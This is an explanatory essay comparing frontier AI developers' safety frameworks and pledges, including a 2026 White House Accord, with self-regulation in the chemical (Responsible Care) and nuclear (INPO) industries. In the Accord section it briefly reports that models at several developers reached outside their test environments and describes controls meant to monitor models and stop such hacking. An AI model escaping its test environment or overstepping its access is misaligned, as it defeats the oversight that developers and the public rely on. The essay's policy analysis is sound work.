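# When industry self-regulation works, and whether frontier AI developers meet the conditions

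## What industry self-regulation is and what frontier AI developers have agreed to

Industry self-regulation is a set of rules for firms' conduct that the firms write and mostly enforce themselves. The firms, or a body they pay for, usually check compliance. Governments often play some part, such as hosting the signing, threatening a law if the firms do nothing, or punishing a firm that lies about its compliance. Stockbrokers, chemical makers and nuclear plant operators have all regulated themselves this way. Since 2023, so have frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

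Industry self-regulation covers two different arrangements. A firm can write a rule for itself alone, as when an airline decides to ground any aircraft that shows a certain fault, or the firms in an industry can write one rule for all their members. A firm can easily adopt or drop its own rule because nobody else has to agree, but it bears the whole burden while its rivals go on as before. An industry rule takes negotiation, and usually a joint body that maintains the text, admits members and perhaps inspects or expels them, but it gives each firm some assurance that its rivals are sharing the burden. Most self-regulation in frontier AI consists of rules that each company writes for itself, even where several companies have signed the same document.

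### Why rivals want common rules, and why the rules tend to fail

If ten oyster growers share a bay and one sells a batch that makes diners ill, restaurants stop buying oysters from that bay, whoever grew them. So although the growers compete for customers, each would like all ten to test their oysters before sale.

Suppose that testing costs each of ten growers $1,000 a season, that a poisoning scare would cost each of them $5,000 in lost sales, and that each grower who tests lowers the chance of a scare by five percentage points. If all ten test, the chance falls by 50 points, which is worth $2,500 to each grower. But one grower's testing is worth only $250 to that grower, and the other $2,250 of benefit goes to the neighbours. Whatever the other nine do, a grower who skips the tests comes out $750 ahead. All ten can work this out, so nobody tests, and each ends up $1,500 worse off than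 under a rule that everyone kept. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without taking on the burden oneself.

The growers might form an association and give members a badge to display, but that creates two new problems. The first is adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme to hide their poor performance behind its reputation. The grower with the dirtiest beds has the most to gain from the badge, while the cleanest grower hardly needs it because buyers already trust its record. The second is moral hazard, in which members become less careful after joining. A member who used to test carefully cuts back, because the badge now attracts buyers and nobody can see or punish the change. Inspection and expulsion would deal with both problems, but they cost money and require competitors to judge each other.

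The growers are trying to protect a reputational commons, which is a reputation that firms share because outsiders cannot tell them apart. One firm's failure therefore harms them all. As with a common pasture, every firm benefits from using the shared reputation, but no single firm gains enough from maintaining it to make the effort worthwhile.

Live Science's opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* applies this reasoning to AI developers and calls them "hostages of one another". The article conflates two opposing pressures. A serious accident at one company could tarnish the whole industry, which gives the others a reason to want common rules. But a company that pushes ahead recklessly may also lead its rivals to do the same, which gives them a reason to break any rules they have.

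### The safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a stake in the idea because it introduced it in 2023.

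In a typical framework, the developer picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. It then tests its models against the threshold, usually before release and often during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add protections, and under some frameworks it must not release the model, or even continue developing it, until those protections are ready.

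OpenAI's framework has two such lines. A model is at "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model is at "Critical" if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. In biology, a model is at High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and at Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

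The twelve frameworks have similar outlines but commit companies to different things. METR found that all twelve include some provision for accountability and for safeguards on release, but only nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development. The table gives METR's findings for eight of the larger companies, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

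| Company | Dangers covered | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN, cyber operations, autonomous AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
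| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber), loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No | No | Yes |

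A "yes" in the table means only that METR found a provision of that type, not that the provision is strict. All twelve frameworks also allow the companies that wrote them to make updates, so any comparison goes out of date.

The frameworks began as purely voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Each company still decides most of what is in its framework.

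### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Frontier AI developers made their earliest joint promise on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* lists the commitments under three headings: safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to red-team their models, with testers deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour in areas such as biology, cyberattack and self-replication. They also agreed to share information with each other about safety risks and attempts to get round safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*.

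The promises were non-binding, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that they applied only to future models more capable than those already on the market. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

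Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body through which several frontier AI developers share safety information. It is the closest thing the industry has to a standing joint organisation, though sharing information is much easier than inspecting or disciplining members.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others have signed since. The membership was wider than in Washington. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI among the original sixteen. Each company promised to publish how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that in the extreme case they had also committed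 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. This is the strongest commitment in any of the joint pledges, but the Seoul text in effect lets each company write its own rules, including what counts as "sufficiently".

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The signed text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces almost in full, bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It sets out four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys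 frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
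3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company puts problems right.

Before the six companies agreed to the clause on hacking, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each recently disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the measures whether or not a law required it.

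According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Accord himself, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing. These two companies, among the largest in technology, had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges, so the most recent American pledge has fewer signatories than the earlier ones.

The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no shared, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company picks its own auditor to check controls that the company itself designed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, counts 308 words in the document and finds no enforcement mechanism, named auditors or deadlines. It also argues that every signatory already had all four layers. If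 so, a company could comply with the Accord without changing anything it does.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful about enforcement. It argues that a public promise gives the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, an opening to punish a company that breaks it. That seems plausible for a company that never hires an auditor, but it is harder to see how it would work for a phrase like "robust internal controls", which a company could claim to have satisfied in many ways.

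### What the autumn of 2026 added

The government and the signatories added to the Accord after the signing. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the same six companies, with SpaceX listed where xAI had signed, and the White House then announced a set of dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

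The new deadlines address part of AI Central's complaint. The announcement mentioned no penalty for missing one, and it described only the purpose of the minimum standards, not their content.

In Paris on 9 November, a group of governments and AI companies backed a broader pledge, a "call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, and says Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven, including Microsoft, and found no timetable or sanctions regime in the French presidency's communiqué.

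The most ambitious scheme, a standards body for frontier AI, is still being planned. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the body with other leading developers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) found that nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers.

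Its planned work would go well beyond the Forum's. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same report, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The founders had not decided who would belong, and they did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments. If it opens with real powers, it would be the first body in frontier AI to write and enforce rules for its members.

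### Eight conditions for success

Whether promises like these change what companies do depends on the circumstances. Researchers have studied this mainly in the chemical industry, which has a code of conduct called Responsible Care, and in American nuclear power, where the operators set up their own inspection body, INPO. The conditions below come from studies of other industries, so whether each one holds for AI has to be checked separately.

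- Few firms: the rules need the cooperation of only a small number of companies.
- A shared reputation: outsiders blame the whole industry for one firm's accident.
- Affordable safety measures: a firm can take them without losing badly to a rival that does not.
- Similar beliefs about risk: the firms roughly agree on what could go wrong and how likely it is.
- Agreed standards: there is a technical measure of whether a firm has complied.
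- Mutual observation: rivals can see what each other actually does about safety.
- A credible threat of regulation: the firms expect the government to step in if they fail.
- Penalties: somebody can punish a firm that breaks the rules, and does.

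## The chemical industry: a code without penalties

American chemical plants must report their toxic releases to the government, whether or not their owners belong to the industry's trade association. This gives economists an unusually good way to test Responsible Care, the code of conduct the association's members ratified in October 1989. They can compare plants whose owners signed up to the code with those whose owners did not, over the same years and under the same laws.

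The industry adopted the code because public trust had collapsed. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful firm could do little to restore trust by itself. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 member firms and later became the American Chemistry Council, therefore made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

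### What the code required

Responsible Care listed over 100 management practices in six parts, covering pollution, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, distribution, the safety of products after sale, and dealings with neighbouring communities. A firm had to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but it did not have to meet any target for emissions or accidents. The pollution section called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each firm decide how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

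Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association advised companies to "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they kept reporting progress. Its stated policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any for this by the time King and Lenox wrote. The association had so little control partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

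The association could still embarrass firms and advise them. Chief executives of leading firms could press those that lagged behind at regional meetings, and workshops passed on better methods. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some scholars thought such pressure could work without formal penalties, because managers care what their peers think and pick up new norms from them. Others expected firms to adopt the code on paper and change nothing in practice.

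### Whether members polluted less

To find out who was right, King and Lenox used government data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because the data cover both methanol and phosgene, a chemical weapon, and a simple total of pounds would have been misleading. They divided the pounds released of each chemical by the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that releases 100 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol scores 100 + 1 = 101. They then estimated the expected score for a plant based on its size, line of business and the year, and classed plants as dirty or clean for their type depending on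 whether they scored above or below it.

Larger firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to be members in 1990. That fits the theory that firms with the most reputation to lose will do the most to protect it. But members also worked in dirtier lines of business, and they polluted more than other firms in the same line.

This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks, though King and Lenox treat it as a sign of opportunism, with poor performers sheltering behind the code. The association dates to 1872, and it imposed the code on firms that had joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, shows that 89% of the member plants in its data belonged to firms that were in the association before the code existed. King and Lenox found no sign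 that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Once bound by the code, members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996, after adjustment for size, name recognition and how dirty they were initially. The difference was small but statistically significant. But members might have differed from other firms in some way that the data did not capture, such as the type of plant they ran, and this could have slowed their improvement whether or not they followed the code.

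King and Lenox therefore also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so cancels out any permanent differences between firms. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But the estimate depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left the code between 1990 and 1996, so the model could easily miss a real effect. As a result, King and Lenox are fairly confident that the code did not make members improve faster, but much less confident that it slowed them down.

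Another comparison partly avoids this problem by including 1987 to 1989, when the association had members but no code. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 12 percentage points among non-member firms and by about one among members. This difference remained significant in the fixed-effects model. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn the attention of outside groups to firms that had not adopted it. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but mostly by improving the behaviour of firms outside it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress while falling behind other firms.

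### Allowing for the kind of firm that joins

Self-selection could bias these comparisons in either direction. The code would look less effective than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, and more effective if they joined because they already planned to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem with data on 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They also used direct counts of employees, because the production figures in the government data were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

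Their method uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. Membership is company-wide, so Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If Responsible Care works, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall too.

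Gamper-Rabindran and Finger built several instruments of this kind from the features of a firm's other plants. For firms with only one plant, they instead used how common membership was in the plant's line of business, whether the firm was a member the year before, and whether it had belonged to the association before the code. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up its sister plants. Statistical tests did not reject the instruments, but such tests cannot prove them valid. The previous year's membership seems the most doubtful instrument, because whatever made a firm a member then may still affect its pollution a year later.

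Their main estimate was that membership raised pollution intensity, meaning toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, by about 5%, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so even its most favourable end would be only a small improvement. The rise of 7–9% that they highlight comes from models that estimate the effect separately for different groups of years, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. If real, a rise of that size would have cancelled at least a year of progress, since pollution intensity across all plants was falling by an average of 6% a year. In the final version of the analysis, with revised data, they found a clearer average rise in pollution of 15.9%.

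The effect also varied between plants. Membership seems to have helped some of the dirtiest plants a little, perhaps through shared advice, while cleaner plants let their pollution intensity rise. Only about 1% of participating plants showed a statistically significant fall attributable to the code. This looks like moral hazard, with firms using membership as a substitute for effort, although the study was not designed to explain why pollution rose.

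Overfishing hurts fishermen directly, but pollution hurts a chemical company's reputation only if people hear about it and mind. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can therefore protect its members by changing public perceptions without reducing pollution. Responsible Care may have done this quite well. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry had set up the programme.

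### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care comes from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, the two economists who also found that it did not reduce pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counts accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members tended to run more hazardous plants and, as with pollution, had a worse raw record: 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants.

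To correct for self-selection, the study used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules forced firms to cut these pollutants anyway, which made the code cheaper to join, but the equipment required mostly cleans or burns gases leaving the plant and does little to prevent explosions or falls. By this method, the code reduced accidents at member plants by 69%, to 1.32 per 100 plants a year from the 4.31 expected without it.

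That figure deserves some scepticism. It implies that, without the code, member plants would have been nearly four times as dangerous as the other plants actually were. It is based on 304 accidents and is significant only at the 10% level, and fatal accidents did not fall significantly. Matching member plants with similar plants outside the code gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would be worth having. Chemical accidents cause about $26 million of property damage each, so the study's estimate of the yearly savings is between $180 million and $800 million.

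If the code did reduce accidents, private incentives may explain why it failed on pollution. A firm that prevents an explosion protects its own plant and workers, and it pays less for insurance and legal claims. Much of the work is also inexpensive, because it involves managers watching for errors and correcting them, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment, and the benefit goes mostly to people outside the company. The law also did not restrict several of the chemicals that firms had to report.

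Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that Responsible Care worked by directing senior managers' attention to safety. The chief executive had to sign the annual report and face other chief executives at regional meetings, and plants had to audit themselves. This attention can be enough when a firm has been neglecting something that is in its own interest, but it does not solve the free-rider problem.

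The reduction in accidents may not have lasted, either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction among members. They suggest that the code may have helped only in its early years, while Bhopal was fresh in people's minds, or that other firms had caught up. If other firms did catch up, that would be good for safety, but the code would be making no further difference.

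### Outside auditors after 2005

Self-assessment was known to be weak. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of the law. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

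By 2002 government regulation already required much of what the code did, and companies were starting to distance themselves from it. The association responded by requiring members, from 2005, to be certified by an independent auditor. They had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. The association also began posting individual companies' performance data on its website, as Quality Digest reported.

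Critics had wanted this reform, but researchers have struggled to find any effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect of certification on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018).

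The most likely reason is that the auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their pollution. The American Chemistry Council describes the audits as ensuring that companies have a management system to drive continual improvement, but a company can have an excellent system for managing pollution and still pollute heavily. Certification has a better record elsewhere. The 2014 paper by Li and colleagues cites two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their performance. But plants seek that certificate by choice, so some may have been improving already.

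The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figure for non-members, so it does not establish whether the code works. King and Lenox's data from the 1990s show why a comparison with non-members is needed.

### How AI safety frameworks compare

Frontier AI developers set their own targets, as chemical firms did under the early code. They also run most of the tests and judge the results themselves, so a company could easily comply only on paper. The White House Accord has the same weakness as the 100 management practices, because it requires companies to have controls but sets no maximum level of risk.

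The frameworks are stricter than Responsible Care in other respects. Responsible Care set no level of pollution at which a firm had to shut a plant, whereas most of the AI frameworks include conditions for halting development. The frameworks are public, while chemical firms sent their self-assessments to their own association. California's law also gives the frameworks legal backing, which Responsible Care lacked. The Accord's signatories were due to hire outside auditors within about three months of signing, while the chemical industry took about sixteen years to do so. Whether these audits achieve more than certification did will depend on whether the auditors test how well safeguards work or merely confirm that the company has procedures.

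AI developers have less common ground, however. Every member of the chemical association adopted the same code, but each AI company has written its own framework.

The chemical evidence also suggests that the frameworks will work better for some dangers than for others. A developer has its own reasons to stop a model from deleting customers' files or breaking into the company's systems, just as a chemical company has its own reasons to prevent a factory fire. But if a model helped somebody start a pandemic, the developer would suffer only a small part of the harm, as a chemical company does with its pollution.

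It will be harder to find out whether the frameworks work. King and Lenox warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few report their performance as thoroughly as chemical manufacturing does. AI has no measure comparable to toxicity-weighted pounds of emissions. It also lacks a good comparison group, because nearly all the leading developers already have frameworks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with few firms, almost all of them usually adopt a code at the same time, so researchers cannot easily separate its effect from other changes.

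## The nuclear industry: inspection by peers

Responsible Care originally let chemical companies assess their own progress. American nuclear operators agreed to much more intrusive inspections. Staff from other companies spend two weeks inside a plant, and every other chief executive in the industry receives the resulting grade.

The arrangement dates from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is a nonprofit whose president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives.

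Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practice before the accident as appalling. The title refers to the utilities' shared reputation, which the worst-run plant could ruin for all of them.

### One inspection, from start to finish

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes INPO's methods in detail because the commission wanted oil companies to set up a similar body. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

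An inspection team has about 20 members. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, and another third are utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest are nuclear staff who join for that one inspection, and none of them may come from the utility under inspection.

The team spends two weeks studying data sent by the plant, then two weeks on site looking at operations, maintenance and engineering. Inspectors watch the operators deal with problems in a simulator and, if the timing allows, start up or shut down the reactor. They also look at how the plant trains people and learns from its mistakes. Writing the report takes another week, and going through it with INPO's president may take one more.

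INPO discourages its inspectors from just working through a checklist. At the Peach Bottom plant in 1985, for example, they found that managers did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching of their staff, and recommended that managers watch the work in person more often. The chemical industry's auditors checked for management systems, and an auditor who similarly checked only whether Peach Bottom had a supervision policy could have missed this problem.

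INPO's leaders present serious findings to the utility's chief executive in person. The plant then replies in writing with the actions it plans to take. INPO follows up most closely at weak plants and sometimes arranges help from other plants. It also uses a private website to share lessons useful to other plants, without naming the plant they came from.

All this requires expert staff. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor, which the utilities paid in proportion to the number of reactors they owned. INPO matches industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot afford to do, so that it can hire inspectors who know at least as much as the people they inspect.

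### Ranking, insurance and the regulator

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference for chief executives, its president takes the 26 utility heads into a private room and reveals every site's grade. About 40% of sites get a 1, another 40–50% get a 2, and 10–15% get a 3 or 4. The head of a utility with a site graded 4 has to explain the grade to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, and one former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

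Chemical executives also pressed one another at meetings, but they had only each company's account of itself. Nuclear executives have a grade from people who have inspected the plant. They can also help a struggling company, for example by lending it experienced staff.

Insurance gives plant owners a financial reason to act on INPO's findings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, covers them against property damage, decontamination costs and interruptions to power. Its representatives may visit INPO's office at least once a year to see the plants' grades, and it charges better-rated sites lower premiums. NEIL also requires plant owners to be active members of INPO, which makes membership close to compulsory. A utility that left would have to show how it would obtain equivalent oversight, and according to the Deepwater Horizon Commission, NEIL's board would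 quickly discuss withdrawing its cover. No utility had tried leaving by 2011.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reinforces both of these pressures because it can shut a plant. INPO and the NRC meet four times a year to discuss trends, and INPO notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant. A utility that ignores its peers therefore risks having to deal with the NRC.

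INPO keeps almost all of its assessments private, arguing that plant staff speak more freely that way. In 1985 a review the utilities had commissioned recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry refused. Secrecy may well make inspections more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are fair.

### How INPO confronted Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known appeal to outside authority came in its dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant. The Deepwater Horizon Commission says this case established INPO's power. By the Commission's account, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and INPO's criticism then led to several top executives losing their jobs.

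The chronology suggests a smaller role for INPO, at least in the shutdown. It comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of the company's board in January 1988, and that the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO found clear evidence of decline in December 1984 and told the company's leaders. A year later its inspectors returned earlier than normal and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and a small team visited to check on progress. By November 1986 the grade had improved only to a 4. Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after getting a 5, although the Deepwater Horizon Commission reports that a 5 triggers a shutdown.

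Whistleblowers prompted the NRC to act. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make its operators more professional. When the engineers could not get the company's managers to fix the problems they saw, they reported them to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. It said it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1988). Witnesses in the company's internal investigation also described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

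The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also pressing Philadelphia Electric. It had imposed three fines in 1983 and 1984 for violations at the plant that resulted from staff errors, and in June 1986 it criticised the company's management. Neither the NRC nor INPO had succeeded by the time the engineers came forward.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown, when Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's approval to restart. The company blamed the operators and sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel of industry advisers it had asked INPO to assemble. Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. When INPO's inspectors reported more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

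Pate then asked the company to send copies of his January 1988 letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's most senior officials. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. In April the company produced a comprehensive plan, after what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

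More than two years of inspections, letters and private meetings had failed to change a company whose executives did not want to listen. INPO's criticism had much more influence once the government was keeping the plant closed.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

The industry's record after Three Mile Island is impressive. The Deepwater Horizon Commission reports that plants became more efficient, automatic emergency shutdowns became far less frequent, and collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. Operators' reports to the NRC show that workers with measurable exposure received an average of 0.16 rem of radiation in 2008, almost 40% less than about a decade earlier. The legal limit was 5 rem a year. Rees presents the industry's transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation.

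It is much harder to establish how much of this INPO caused. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO has no non-members to compare against, because it inspects every commercial nuclear site in the country.

Regulation changed at the same time. The NRC had long believed that it should regulate plants, not the people running them. Wellock (2021) describes how Three Mile Island and later mishaps pushed it to judge management as well, and how its relations with the industry became highly adversarial. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for any safety culture to the protest movements of the time, whose members learned enough engineering and law to identify faults in individual plants. The utilities also had commercial reasons to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts.

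There was also at least one very serious lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten most of the way through part of the reactor vessel's lid. If the thin layer of metal that remained had given way, the loss of cooling water could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island, according to Lochbaum (2017). He writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades by then, and the NRC had its own inspectors on site. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised both bodies for lacking rigour and asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

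INPO probably helped. It brought people who knew how to run a reactor into other companies' plants, and it examined management at a time when the NRC was unsure whether to do so itself. But the safety data cannot show how much INPO added to what regulation alone would have achieved.

### Why utilities were easier to police than most companies

When the utilities founded INPO, most had regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. A utility in Georgia did not lose customers if one in Illinois ran its reactors better. It could therefore lend the others its best engineers, or admit a mistake to them, without helping a competitor.

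The plants were also alike. They stood on fixed sites and used a few known designs, so an operator from one plant could judge another's work, and a mistake at one was a useful warning to the rest. After operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods in March 1986, Pate complained that the company had not trained them on similar errors at other plants. His complaint made sense only because the plants' equipment and procedures were so similar.

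INPO reinforced this common technical language by writing "good practice" documents for the whole industry and by evaluating and accrediting each utility's training programmes. It also had a regulator to work alongside from the start, since nobody could run a nuclear plant without a federal licence.

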